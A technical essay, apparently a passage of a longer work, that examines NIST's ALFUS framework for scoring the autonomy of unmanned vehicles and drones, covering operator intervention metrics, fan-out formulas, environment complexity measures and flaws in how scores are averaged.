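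Army ground vehicles raised the same problem. NIST's *ALFUS Workshop #6* (2004) gives, without a source, figures that seemed to be common at the time: operators spent 20% to 30% of their time driving by hand or fixing mobility problems, and 50% to 60% on the payload, meaning the cameras and other equipment that the vehicle carries. Such a vehicle belongs at levels 7 to 9 if only the driving counts, but at levels 1 to 3 if the payload counts too, because the operator is then working 70% to 90% of the time.

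A slower machine can also get a better score. If the bridge drone flew at half speed whenever it was flying itself, the flight would last 111 minutes, and the operator would still steer for 9 of them. The operator's share would fall from 15% to 8%, although the drone would be no better at avoiding cables.

The percentage also does not show how the operator's time is spread out. Nine minutes of work in an hour could be one stretch of steering, which leaves the operator free for the other 51 minutes, or 54 ten-second corrections, which interrupt the operator about once every 67 seconds and leave little time for anything else. Participants at the fifth workshop thought the time between interventions would be a useful metric for this axis, but it did not become a separate metric in Volume II.

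### Plans and orders

Huang and colleagues name the planning metric "Ratio of Human Planning Time / Mission Time" but describe it as the portion of the plan that people generate in advance, which is a different quantity. The bridge drone's operator planned the whole route in 30 minutes, so the human share of the plan is 100%, while planning time over mission time is 50%. If the drone flies the same route twenty times, the planning time per flight drops to 1.5 minutes, or 2.5% of the mission, but the human share of the plan is still 100%.

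Planning software makes it harder to determine the operator's share of the work. At the third workshop, Robert Wade of the Army's aviation and missile research centre argued that a planning system on a separate computer can have a different level of autonomy from the robot that carries out the plan. Kerry Pavek regarded such tools as automation, not as autonomous systems. The sixth workshop took up the subject again, asking whether software at a command post that plans for a vehicle is part of the unmanned system. If it is, the system plans for itself. Otherwise, the plan comes from outside the system but not from a human, and a metric that records the human share cannot record that.

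The level of the operator's orders is easier to observe. The seven levels, from lowest to highest, are servo, autopilot, route, mission tasks, tactical goals, strategic goals and mission. For the bridge drone, a servo order changes the speed of a motor, an autopilot order sets a heading and height, and a route order is a line of waypoints. A mission task might be to photograph the third pier. At the mission level, the operator asks for an inspection of the bridge and the drone determines the lower-level orders.

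Most flights involve several of these steps. An operator might assign the whole inspection at the start and then steer the drone by hand around the cables. The flight's level could then be the highest or one of the lowest, and the metric has no rule for choosing between them. Recording only the most common order would not help much, because steering by hand takes hundreds of small orders and assigning a mission takes one.

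The machine must also be able to interpret a high-level order, and participants at the third workshop counted the vocabulary a system understands as part of its autonomy. But the level of an order does not indicate whether the machine will carry it out correctly. A drone can accept the order "inspect the bridge" and then photograph the wrong side of it.

### Workload

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the workload scale does not define low, medium and high. They ask whether workload could be judged by the number of screens the operator handles, the number of mouse clicks or keystrokes a task takes, or the percentage of time the operator can look away from the screens. These measures would often give different results. Someone who stares at a single screen for an hour and never touches the mouse has a low workload by the first two measures and a very high one by the third.

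Participants in the fifth workshop suggested other factors, including how complex the human's task is, how long it takes to plan and carry out a solution, and how many other activities the person can manage at once. They also pointed out that pushing a button, latching a switch and manipulating something with dexterity differ in difficulty, even if they take the same amount of time. They proposed measuring difficulty by how often people make mistakes.

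Huang and colleagues warn that an operator's workload depends on training, experience and physical condition, and that different evaluators may notice different things. A novice could report a high workload and an expert a low one after flying the same drone around the same bridge. The score then describes one operator using one machine, although ALFUS assigns it to the machine. At the fifth workshop, someone proposed that the skill a machine requires should fall as its level of autonomy rises. That would at least make skill something to record instead of a source of error.

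### When the machine asks for help

At the bottom of the communication scale, people decide what the machine communicates. One step up, the machine offers a complete set of information or alternatives, and on the third step it ranks the information by priority. On the fourth it asks the operator for approval, and on the fifth it starts appropriate communications with the operator. On the sixth it finds the correct person to contact, who may not be the operator, and on the seventh it negotiates with the people concerned. A bridge drone on the top step might find a closed footpath beneath its route, contact the site manager and agree on a different time to fly there.

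Such conversations take up people's time, so a machine that scores well for communication can lose points for intervention time. Participants at the fifth workshop asked how the metrics would treat a highly capable robot that foresees problems and contacts a human, compared with one that leaves its operator to deal with unplanned failures.

Suppose one drone flies dangerously close to the cables without warning, and the operator needs 9 minutes to get it out. Another detects the cables in advance and calls the operator twice, for 5 minutes each time. The second drone takes 10 minutes of help, or 17% of the flight, so it scores slightly worse than the first on intervention time but better on communication. Volume II includes both metrics but does not explain how to assess a machine that does better on one and worse on the other.

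An early call deserves a higher score only if the operator was needed, because a drone that called unnecessarily would also be starting communications by itself. The scale addresses this with the word "appropriate", which it uses on three of its seven steps, but it gives no test for what is appropriate. An assessor would have to review the calls afterwards and judge which ones were worth making.

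The same tension arose in defining the highest level of the scale. NIST records that the seventh workshop, in October 2004, discussed a draft in which that level involved no human interaction. Volume II instead describes the interaction as "approaching zero" and includes negotiation, so even the most independent systems still communicate with people.

### Where an interaction begins and ends

Every time-based metric needs a start and an end for each interaction. Participants at the sixth workshop asked how to identify these points, how many test runs the statistics would require, and whether to hold other factors constant. They decided that a group of volunteers lacked the resources to develop a full testing process and that such a process should stay outside the framework. Volume II, published three years later, has no procedure for timing an interaction.

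The choice of when an interaction starts and ends can change its measured length severalfold. Suppose the bridge drone sends an alert. The operator looks at it and thinks for 40 seconds, types a command in 5 seconds, and then watches for 30 seconds to check that the command worked. The interaction lasted 5 seconds if only the typing counts, 45 seconds if the thinking counts too, and 75 seconds if the checking is also included.

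*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) divides interaction time into four parts: reviewing the robots and choosing which one needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and giving the command. Only the last involves touching the controls, and in Olsen and Wood's experience it is a minor part when someone runs several robots. The rest happens mostly in the operator's mind, so a log of keystrokes and joystick movements would miss most of the work, however precisely it was timed.

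### Neglect tolerance and fan-out

The operator's involvement can also be measured by timing how long the machine can go without attention. Huang and colleagues mention this property, neglect tolerance, as another way to measure intervention time when people and machines share the initiative. Two quantities describe it. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring performance back up.

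*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) describes an experiment by the roboticist Michael Goodrich and colleagues on how neglect affects a single robot's performance. They tried four control schemes, starting with pure teleoperation and increasing in autonomy. In another of the schemes, the user set waypoints and the robot worked out how to reach them. Longer neglect hurt performance less under the schemes that gave the robot more autonomy. But the robot's own decisions were worse than the user's, so a robot that tolerates neglect may still perform better with help.

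From NT and IT one can estimate fan-out (FO), the number of similar machines one operator can run at once. A machine goes through a repeating cycle: the operator attends to it for IT, and then it runs alone for NT. The whole cycle lasts NT + IT. The operator can fill that cycle with other machines, each of which also needs IT, so the number of machines is the length of the cycle divided by the time each one takes:

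FO = (NT + IT) / IT

If a drone runs alone for 8 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, one operator can handle (8 + 2) / 2 = 5 such drones. The operator attends to the first drone from minute 0 to minute 2, the second from 2 to 4, and so on, finishing with the fifth at minute 10. By then the first drone has been alone for 8 minutes and needs attention again.

The inverse of the formula, IT / (NT + IT), is the share of the operator's time that one machine takes up. Researchers call this share robot attention demand, and for this drone it is 20%. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (2020) treats fan-out as the inverse of this share, which connects fan-out to the intervention time in ALFUS. The bridge flight's 15% would correspond to a fan-out of 6.7, so one operator could in theory run six such drones. Including monitoring raises the share to 55% and lowers the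 fan-out to 1.8, so the operator can run only one.

*Plan or not* (2014) tested whether a robot that could plan needed less of its operator's time in search and rescue. Participants directed a remote robot and answered puzzle questions as a second task, and the experiment recorded the percentage of their time that went to the robot. Fan-out was 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not, equivalent to about 43% and 60% of a person's time per robot. The planning robot was easier to manage, but rounding down to whole robots raises the practical number only from one to two.

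Neglect time depends on how good the performance has to be. Suppose the drone's photographs stay sharp for 8 minutes without attention and usable for 20. With 2 minutes of interaction, fan-out is 5 for a client who wants sharp photographs and 11 for one who wants usable ones. Researchers also use the term for different things. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* lists the time until performance falls below expectation, the time needed to catch up, the time a machine sits idle, and the time it operates without intervention. An idle machine might count as tolerating neglect very well if researchers measure idle time, but very badly if they measure the time until performance falls below expectation.

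The formula also assumes that the machine keeps working while the operator attends to it. Olsen and Wood replace neglect time with activity time (AT), which is how long the robot makes effective progress after a command, and write FO = AT / IT. They relate the two through the overlap O, the fraction of interaction time during which the robot is also active:

AT = O × IT + NT

A car moves nearly all the time that its driver is steering, so O is close to 1, but its neglect time is close to zero, so one person cannot drive two cars at once. A factory robot stands still during setup, so O is 0, but it may then run for months. Dividing the equation by IT gives FO = O + NT / IT. The drone with a neglect time of 8 minutes and an interaction time of 2 minutes therefore has a fan-out of 5 if it keeps working while the operator attends to it and 4 if it has to stop.

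### The same robot with different scores

Olsen and Wood tested these ideas on simulated robots searching a maze for ten targets. The "simple" robot headed straight for its goal and stopped at the first obstacle. The "bounce" robot bounced off obstacles but got stuck in dead ends. The "plan" robot could detect obstacles within a certain radius and find a way around them. Each user had 18 robots, far more than they were likely to need, and the experimenters measured fan-out as the average number active at any moment.

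| Condition | Simple | Bounce | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% obstacles, large display | 1.46 | 2.94 | 5.11 |
| 22% obstacles, large display | 1.84 | 3.36 | 9.09 |
| 35% obstacles, small display | 1.12 | 2.47 | 3.97 |

More capable robots had a higher fan-out in every condition, as expected of a measure of independence. But the plan robot's fan-out also rose by almost 80% when the maze had fewer obstacles, with no change to the robot. A human independence score therefore partly reflects the difficulty of the surroundings, which ALFUS is designed to score on a separate axis.

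The small display forced users to scroll around the maze, which alone reduced the plan robot's fan-out by more than a fifth. The third ALFUS workshop had discussed such a case, a capable system with a very bad interface. Pavek worried that the group was drifting from autonomy into human factors, the study of how people work with machines. James Albus of NIST replied that this was appropriate, because anyone studying the benefits of autonomy has to consider human factors too. Another participant said that one can at least measure intervention. The maze results support Albus, since the interface changed how many robots a person could use, but they also mean that a contractor could raise a vehicle's score by giving testers a bigger screen.

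Speed also affected fan-out. The simple robot's fan-out fell from 2.54 to 1.21 to 0.89 at three increasing speeds, because a faster robot reaches the next obstacle sooner. At 0.89, the user could not keep even one robot moving all the time. The month after Olsen and Wood presented their paper, participants at the fifth ALFUS workshop asked whether a vehicle's autonomy level would change if it drove at a different speed in the same environment, as it would if the level were measured by fan-out.

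The users' motivation affected the results. In the early trials some paid volunteers made little effort, and fan-out was low, although video recordings showed they could have done better. Olsen and Wood then had groups of eight race for cash prizes, and the scores became higher and more uniform.

### Why the real number is lower

The five drones in the example keep the operator busy all the time, because each needs attention exactly when the operator has finished with the one before. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Three of the example drones keep the operator busy 60% of the time and four keep the operator busy 80% of the time, so by this limit the operator should run three.

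Real drones also run into trouble at inconvenient moments, and then they have to wait. Cummings and Mitchell distinguish three kinds of waiting. A drone waits while the operator works out what to do about it. It waits in a queue if the operator is busy with another drone. And it waits if the operator has not noticed that it needs anything, which they call a loss of situation awareness. They count the first kind as part of interaction time and add the other two as wait time (WT):

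FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With no waiting, this is the same as the original formula. If the drone with 8 minutes of neglect time and 2 minutes of interaction time waits an average of 2 minutes in each cycle, fan-out drops from 5 to 8 / (2 + 2) + 1 = 3. If it waits 6 minutes, fan-out drops to 2.

To measure how long drones wait, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Most were military officers or trainees, and nine had flown aircraft. The drones flew their planned routes on their own, but the operator had to change the plans when something unexpected happened, which was 7 times in an easier half-hour session and 13 times in a harder one. Three people worked at each of four levels of assistance. The lowest level showed the schedule as a table of text, and the second showed it as a coloured timeline. The third also highlighted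 busy periods on the timeline and recommended changes. The highest used the timeline and armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

Waits averaged 81.5 seconds while operators worked on a solution, 35.0 seconds in a queue, and 263.7 seconds because operators had not noticed a problem. Unnoticed problems caused 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Typically, an operator forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or failed to redirect a drone that flew into a threat area.

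Including the waits cut the calculated number of drones one operator could control by between 36% and 67% in the harder session. The smallest cut was for operators with the highest level of assistance, who only had to veto the use of weapons. Those who received recommendations struggled most, because they kept trying to perfect the schedule and missed other problems. These differences are uncertain because there were only three people at each level, and Cummings and Mitchell say the small sample limits how far the results generalise. They present the revised formula as an upper limit on how many drones someone can control, not a prediction.

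These results show a flaw in intervention time that the bridge flight did not. The experimenters identified unnoticed problems by finding periods when a drone needed help and the operator did nothing. Intervention time would count those periods as independent operation, so a drone would score better when its operator overlooked that it was in trouble.

Measured neglect time can also be too high because it leaves out the operator's judgement. Olsen and Wood first measured it by putting a robot at a random place in the maze, giving it a random goal, and timing it until it arrived or got stuck. This consistently overestimated how long users left the robots alone. Users saw dead ends coming and stepped in early, and they often set nearby goals because they did not trust the robots with distant ones. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) presents a new model that accounts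 for this by separating how long a robot can run by itself from how long a human thinks it can. In the paper's study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people managed.

For example, an operator who trusts the 8-minute drone for only 4 minutes gets a fan-out of (4 + 2) / 2 = 3 instead of 5. Trusting it for 12 minutes would not help, because the drone still needs attention after 8. The drone's ability therefore sets the maximum fan-out, and the actual fan-out falls further below it as the operator's estimate gets worse. An operator could run more drones after spending an afternoon learning what they can do, even if the drones stay the same.

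IEEE Spectrum reports much larger numbers from work funded by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, in which single operators effectively managed more than 100 ground and air vehicles and were overloaded only 3% of the time in one especially demanding multi-day exercise. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, 2023) examines this question using results from the agency's programme on swarms in cities. Under the original formula, a fan-out of 100 would require each vehicle to take up no more than 1% of its operator's time.

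The formula may not apply to swarms. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, criticises the older models for assuming that a person interacts with machines one at a time. If one order can send twenty drones to search a street, the operator spends the interaction time only once for all twenty. In that case, a low fan-out reflects the limits of running machines individually, and better ways of commanding groups could let one person run more machines without making any of them more independent.

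### Who does the seven jobs

ALFUS also has a way to set the level without timing anyone. It starts from the seven abilities in its definition of autonomy (sensing, perceiving, analysing, communicating, planning, deciding and acting) and asks how far the human and the machine each perform them. Huang and colleagues give five reference levels:

- **Remote control or teleoperation:** a human outside the machine directly controls all seven.
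- **Human lead:** the human controls more than the machine does.
- **Shared:** both put in equivalent effort.
- **Machine lead:** the machine controls more than the human does.
- **Fully autonomous:** the machine performs all seven.

Huang and colleagues suggest that "shared" can mean anything from 45% to 55%, or another range that a programme chooses. The shared level need not be in the middle of the scale, and some participants wanted a logarithmic scale.

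The two approaches can give opposite results. Suppose the bridge drone completes its inspection alone while an operator watches the screen for all 60 minutes. If monitoring counts, the operator's share of the time is 100% and the drone ranks at the bottom of the scale, but by the seven abilities it is fully autonomous. Huang and colleagues discuss this as a difference between a human-centred and a machine-centred view, and choose the machine-centred one because a person can take part throughout an operation without performing the machine's functions for it.

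Conversely, a drone can reach level 10 without being fully autonomous by the seven abilities. It might do everything itself except choose where to land, which takes its operator 20 seconds, or about 0.6% of an hour's flight. That is close enough to zero for level 10, but a human still made one of the drone's decisions, possibly the most important one.

The seven abilities are the better guide for a buyer who wants to know what a machine can do, since a score based on them does not change with how nervous the operator is or how large the screen is. But they are harder to measure. When one party senses and the other decides, there is no obvious unit for calculating each one's percentage of the effort. Counting abilities would make the drone whose operator chooses the landing site six-sevenths autonomous, but this assumes that deciding and sensing count equally and that each is done entirely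 by one side. Huang and colleagues call measuring these abilities an open issue. They list signs of independence, such as sensing a wider area or producing a larger part of the plan, but give no amounts.

They also try to link the abilities to the five metrics. For example, less intervention time would indicate that the machine does more of the sensing, perceiving and acting, and a smaller human share of the planning would indicate that it does more of the analysing, planning and deciding. Workload, the one metric for which nobody had defined a scale, is linked to all seven abilities.

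Programmes may add levels between the five. Huang and colleagues give one possible set of eight names and another of eleven, which includes both "human guided" and "advanced human guided" without explaining the difference. The FCS contractors proposed five levels: remote control, teleoperation, human directed, human aided and autonomous. Huang and colleagues consider this list consistent with theirs, but it separates remote control from teleoperation and has "human directed" instead of "shared" as the third level from the bottom.

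## Scoring the mission and the environment

A washing machine scores at or near level 10 on the human independence axis. Someone spends a minute loading it and choosing a programme, and then it fills, heats, spins and drains by itself for an hour, so the operator's share of the time is 1/61, or less than 2%. It also fits the ALFUS definition of an unmanned system, which covers stationary machines.

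Huang, Messina and Albus (2003), in *Autonomy Level Specification for Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles*, trace the objection to scoring autonomy only by independence from an operator to the first workshop, where participants saw task complexity and adaptability to the environment as key aspects of autonomy. A washing machine, for example, has a simple task and never has to adapt to a new place.

The mission and environment axes, which also run from 0 to 10, separate the washing machine from, for example, a scout vehicle that checks whether a convoy can use a 10-kilometre road and needs its operator for 25% of the time. The summary table that Huang and colleagues provide would give roughly these scores:

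| Axis | Washing machine | Scout vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Human independence | about 10 | 7 to 9 |
| Mission complexity | 1 to 3 | 4 to 6 |
| Environmental complexity | 0 to 3 | 4 to 6 |

The scores are ranges because the table groups levels 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. Baker and Phillips (2025), in *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels*, conclude that the eleven ALFUS levels are really five. They acknowledge that the complexity of the system, the environment and the task all affect autonomy, but leave complexity out of their own six levels for satellites "for now". They say none of the scales they reviewed makes complexity explicit, but those scales included ALFUS, which has one axis for the task and another for the environment. Without such axes, a satellite that photographs one field every day could get the same level as one that inspects a tumbling wreck, if both plan and carry out their missions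 unaided.

### Four groups of mission metrics

Huang and colleagues sort the mission metrics into four groups. The table gives one item from each, applied to the scout vehicle.

| Group | What the assessor records | Scout vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical behaviour and tasking | Number of subtasks | 4: drive the road, measure the bridges, look for obstructions, report |
| Collaboration | Where collaboration takes place, in four steps from nowhere to the whole mission | Low: its own subsystems work together, but it has no partners |
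| Planning and analysis | Share of the mission that it can perform without a prepared plan | 30%: it finds its own way around 3 km of flooding |
| Situation awareness | How far its understanding extends in time: perceiving, comprehending or predicting | Comprehending: it works out that the water is too deep for trucks |

To count subtasks, an assessor must first split the mission into pieces small enough to score, which is called task decomposition. The count depends on how finely they split it. Huang and colleagues offer a military decomposition with nine levels, from a division down to a single actuator, and a simplified one with three: group tasks, vehicle tasks and skills. They also note that a task may break down differently for machines with different capabilities. If one scout can inspect a bridge with a camera on a tall mast and another has to drive down to the riverbank, the second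 has more subtasks and so a more complex mission.

A single vehicle can score well on complexity, though it cannot score well on the Air Force's chart. Huang and colleagues consider driving through busy traffic and identifying a person in a large city to be complex tasks for one vehicle, because they involve a lot of knowledge or uncertainty.

The planning metric has a different problem, which is that it overlaps with the human independence axis. If the scout can do 30% of its mission without a prepared plan, people presumably planned the other 70%, and the human independence axis already records the human share of the plan. Better planning software would therefore raise the vehicle's score on both axes.

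The planning and awareness metrics also describe the vehicle more than the mission. According to NIST, participants at the fourth workshop placed a competent human's performance at around level 8 of the mission axis, which again describes the performer. The group never settled whether a mission's complexity should depend on who performs it. Some members argued that it should, because humans and machines handle tasks differently and so break them down differently. Others replied that a mission has the same requirements whoever performs it. The second view is more useful for comparing vehicles. Two vehicles scouting the same road should get the same mission score, and any difference between them should show up in how well they do it and how much help they need.

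### The solution ratio

For the environment, Huang and colleagues propose a measure called the solution ratio:

solution ratio = possible choices / correct choices

A choice is correct if it meets the objectives of the task. In the middle of a large, flat field, a robot that can move in eight directions may safely take any of them, so the ratio of possible choices to correct ones is 8/8 = 1. It would still be 1 if the robot could move in a hundred directions. At a junction with four exits, only one of which leads to the robot's destination, the ratio is 4/1 = 4. If rubble blocks all four exits, no choice is correct, and Huang and colleagues treat 4/0 as infinitely complex. A robot that has broken down has no choices, which gives 0/0, and they call this undefined.

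The summary table inverts the ratio, dividing solutions by possibilities. The field still scores 1, but the junction scores 0.25 and the blocked junction 0, so lower numbers now mean harder places. This version is more convenient because every place with at least one possible choice scores between 0 and 1, but anyone who quotes a solution ratio has to say which version they mean.

The result also depends on what counts as a choice. Suppose one robot's software chooses between the junction's four exits and another's chooses between 360 compass headings, 20 of which lead into the correct exit. The ratio of possible choices to correct ones is 4 for the first robot and 360/20 = 18 for the second. To compare the two robots, the assessor has to count choices the same way for both.

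To score a whole route, Huang and colleagues propose dividing the operating area into spaces of a set size, calculating a ratio for each and accumulating the results, but they do not define the size or explain how to accumulate the results. Adding the ratios would give ten squares of open field a total of 10 and two four-way junctions a total of 8, so the field would count as more complex. Multiplying them gives 1 for the field and 16 for the junctions, which makes more sense because there are sixteen ways through two such junctions and only one is correct.

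### The narrow bridge

On a bridge, the only possible direction may be forward, which is also correct. The solution ratio is then 1/1 = 1, the same as in the open field, even if the vehicle has only a few centimetres to spare on each side. Huang and colleagues make the same point with a railway and a tunnel through rubble, which both have a ratio of 1 but differ in difficulty.

Huang and colleagues therefore add a grade for how hard the correct choice is to carry out. The table applies their five grades to a vehicle 2 metres wide. The 3-metre and 6-metre bridges are only illustrations, but 5% is their own example of minimal clearance.

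| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestrictive | Open space that the vehicle can cross anywhere | A field |
| Low restrictive | Clearance that takes only rudimentary perception, planning and control | A 6-metre bridge |
| Restrictive | Clearance that still takes advanced perception, planning and control | A 3-metre bridge |
| Highly restrictive | Minimal clearance | A 2.1-metre bridge |
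| Beyond the vehicle's physical capability | No clearance | A 1.9-metre bridge |

The 2.1-metre bridge leaves this vehicle 5 centimetres of clearance on each side. A vehicle 1 metre wide would have 55 centimetres and get an easier grade on the same bridge. The grade therefore depends on both the vehicle and the bridge.

The grade brings back the subjective "difficulty" that the group had removed from the name of this axis. Two assessors would agree on the bottom two rows of the table by measuring, but they might well differ on whether the 3-metre bridge takes "advanced" perception. Huang and colleagues also give no rule for combining the grade with the ratio, so it is unclear whether a narrow bridge with a ratio of 1 is harder than a wide junction with a ratio of 4.

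### Mud, traffic and obstacles

Before the solution ratio, the group tried to list everything in the surroundings that might matter. The list's nine categories include weather, urban features, electromagnetic interference and navigation aids. The more specific draft measures include obstacle density, which is the number of obstacles per square kilometre, in bands from fewer than 10 to 1,000, and obstacle frequency, which ranges from less than one every five minutes to as many as ten per second.

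Obstacle density is a better measure than obstacle frequency for comparing vehicles, because frequency depends on speed. If a road has an obstacle every 50 metres, a vehicle travelling at 5 metres per second meets one every 10 seconds, and a vehicle travelling twice as fast meets one every 5 seconds. Judged by frequency, the same road would be a more complex environment for the faster vehicle.

Factors also interact. Huang and colleagues give the example of clay, which may be easy to cross until heavy rain makes it almost impassable for a light vehicle that steers by skidding. Scoring soil and weather separately would miss this. The group had not worked out formulas for these factors, and the scale for the solution ratio was still "to be defined" when Volume II appeared.

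Later work on small drones used the same three axes but let the user choose what to measure. The *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (2023) suggests features for underground and indoor flights, including the cross-section of a passage, the light level, the number of crashes and the percentage of the task completed. A tester can easily record all of these, but the crashes and the completion percentage describe how well the drone flew rather than the environment. The *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (2022) also defines the environment score by the drone's performance, from 0 for a drone that cannot work efficiently even in simple environments to 1 for a drone that performs well in complex ones.

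### Where the mission ends and the environment begins

At the four-way junction, only one exit is correct because the robot has a destination. If its task is to map the neighbourhood, all four exits are correct and the ratio falls from 4 to 1, although the junction is the same. The environment score therefore depends on the mission. Huang and colleagues limit this effect by leaving efficiency and strategy out of the environment score, so a slow road to the destination is as correct as a fast one. They cannot remove it entirely, because without a task no choice is correct or incorrect.

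Some things affect both mission complexity and environmental complexity. A person trapped under rubble is part of the environment, but finding that person is also the purpose of a rescue mission. The group also counts enemies toward both, listing adversaries under mission complexity and enemy fire and decoys under environmental complexity.

The group considered merging the two axes, and Huang shows a simplified diagram that does so, but most members preferred to keep them separate. They had no guidelines for deciding which axis a given factor belongs to. One assessor might count an ambush as part of the mission, another as part of the environment, and a third as both. Two vehicles' scores could therefore differ only because different people assessed them.

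### Ditches and vehicle size

Suppose one route to a farm crosses a wide ditch and another crosses a narrow footbridge. A large vehicle can easily drive over the ditch but can't fit on the bridge, while a small vehicle can easily cross the bridge but would get trapped in the ditch. Neither route is more complex in general, so an environment score worked out for one vehicle is a poor guide to how the other would do.

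A vehicle's ability to cross a ditch depends on the size of its wheels and has little to do with its decisions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a longer arm, a better camera or a faster processor could affect the mission and environment levels. They ask whether a ground vehicle should lose points because it cannot fly, and whether an amphibious vehicle should outrank one that works only on land.

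One solution is to compare only similar machines. Participants at the first workshop had already asked whether small and large robots should be evaluated separately, and Huang and colleagues suggest grouping machines by size, type, mission, environment or programme. They do not know how narrow the groups should be, for example whether to separate fixed-wing aircraft from helicopters. Narrower groups make comparisons fairer but leave fewer machines to compare. Grouping by size would also prevent a buyer from comparing a large vehicle with a small one.

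NIST also took the more practical approach of building the environment. *RoboCupRescue Robot League Arena Fabrication Guide* (Jacoff and Virts, 2025) describes standard obstacles and test lanes for emergency-response robots, including stairs, ramps and gravel. One lane for drones uses half-size versions of the obstacles in another lane, and drones usually fly it in the dark and without GPS. Drones tested in this lane face the same environment, so they can be compared without calculating its complexity. The lane is still harder for a wide drone than for a narrow one, but that is useful information for a fire service that has to search narrow corridors. The results apply only to places that resemble the lane.

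### The ant and the robot

Huang and colleagues ask whether an ant, which gets no help from people, has the same level of autonomy as a fully autonomous robot. If one scale covers everything, both might score 10, the top level, for human independence and differ only in their missions and environments. If levels are relative to context, the ant's 10 and the robot's 10 are not comparable.

ALFUS does not apply to the ant, because nobody assigns it goals. But the same question arises with machines, since a robot that vacuums an empty hall and a vehicle that crosses a city could both reach level 10 if they work without help. Huang and colleagues advise programmes to specify a level only once they understand the missions and environments, and doubt that comparisons between programmes will always be feasible.

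Durst, Gray and Trentini (2013), in *Development of a non-contextual model for determining the autonomy level*, left out the mission and environment. They test the components of an unmanned system and turn the results into a single number for its autonomous potential. A washing machine would probably score badly, since it has little perception or planning to test, so this approach might avoid the original problem without the two extra axes. But a buyer cannot use the number to predict whether a vehicle will manage a particular road. In *A Framework for Predicting the Mission-Specific Performance of Autonomous Unmanned Systems* (2014), Durst, Gray and colleagues therefore added a separate prediction of how well a system will perform a given set of missions at a given level of autonomy. They calculated this prediction for a drone tracking a target and compared it with field tests.

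## Turning the scores into one level

An assessor who applies every ALFUS metric to every part of a mission ends up with dozens of scores, but the Army's contract writers wanted a single level. Huang and colleagues describe four steps for reducing the scores:

1. Choose the metrics that apply and give each one a weight.
2. Decompose the mission into tasks and subtasks until the smallest are detailed enough to score.
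3. Score the smallest subtasks on each metric.
4. Average the scores upward, from subtasks to tasks and from tasks to the whole mission.

The assessor does this separately for each of the three axes. If the vehicle is still a concept and nobody can fully break down its mission, the assessor scores only the top layer of tasks. Averaging the results across the axes would then give a single number for the vehicle's contextual autonomous capability.

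### Weights that add up to more than they should

Huang and colleagues illustrate the averaging with a vehicle that scouts a route. One of its smallest subtasks is to move to a standoff position, and this subtask scores 6 on a metric with a weight of 1 and 8 on a metric with a weight of 1.2. They multiply each score by its weight, add the results and divide by the number of metrics:

(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 15.6 / 2 = 7.8

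To get a weighted average, they should have divided by the sum of the weights, which is 2.2:

15.6 / 2.2 = 7.1

The published formula can give a result higher than any of the scores that went into it. With weights of 1 and 1.2, a subtask that scores 6 on both metrics gets (6 + 7.2) / 2 = 6.6. One that scores 10 on both gets (10 + 12) / 2 = 11, on a scale that ends at 10. The error compounds because the assessor repeats the calculation at every layer. If the same weights applied throughout, perfect scores would produce 12.1 for a task and 13.3 for the mission.

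A weight of zero causes the opposite error. Huang and colleagues had no guidelines for setting weights yet, so they temporarily allowed only 1 for a relevant metric and 0 for an irrelevant one, although they also used a weight of 1.2. Suppose a subtask scores 6 and 8 on two relevant metrics, and a third metric doesn't apply. Dividing by three gives 4.7, which lowers the vehicle's score because of the irrelevant metric. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives 7. Huang and colleagues ask whether the weights should always add up to one, which would solve both problems, but they leave the question open.

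### How finely to split the mission

Suppose the scout vehicle that checks a road for a convoy scores 9 for mission complexity on driving and 5 on each of its other three subtasks. The average is 24/4 = 6. Another assessor might split the driving into following the road, avoiding obstacles and getting around floods, and score each of them 9. The average of the six subtasks is then 42/6 = 7, so the mission moves up a level only because the second assessor counted driving as three subtasks instead of one.

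Giving each of the three driving subtasks a third of the original weight would bring the average back to 6, but Huang and colleagues allowed no task weight other than 1.

The assessor also needs to put all the metrics on one scale before averaging them. The operator's share of the time is a percentage, workload is rated low, medium or high, and the level of the operator's orders has seven steps. An order to carry out a mission task, the fourth step, becomes 5 if the steps are spread evenly from 0 to 10, but 5.7 if each step is worth a seventh of 10. Huang and colleagues say guidelines for the scales are needed but do not supply them.

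A vehicle usually has more than one mission, and Huang and colleagues ask whether its level should be a weighted average over all of them. They worry that decomposing every mission in every environment would take enormous effort. A weighted average would also penalise versatility. If the scout vehicle scores 6 on its road mission and its engineers then teach it to patrol a fence, which scores 2, its average drops to 4 although it can now do more.

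### The 0 to 10 table

Once each axis has a score, the assessor compares it with a summary table of what the levels mean. In shortened form, it reads:

| Level | Mission | Environment | Operator's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Teams of teams, planned entirely in real time | Fewest solutions, most change and risk | Approaching zero |
| 7 to 9 | Teams, with a lot of real-time planning | Highly dynamic, complex, adversarial | 6% to 35% |
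| 4 to 6 | One vehicle, with limited real-time planning | Dynamic but simple | 36% to 65% |
| 1 to 3 | Subsystem tasks and skills | Static and simple | 66% to 95% |
| 0 | Simplest tasks | Static and simple | Remote control |

The percentages leave gaps between levels. A machine whose operator is busy 4% of the time falls between levels 9 and 10, and one whose operator is busy 97% of the time between 0 and 1. According to Huang's *ALFUS Workshop #7 Summary* (2004), military users expected 5% to 10% human interaction even at the highest level, while researchers still hoped for none. Participants suggested a range of 0% to 10% for level 10, but under the later table a machine that needs its operator 8% of the time gets level 9 at most.

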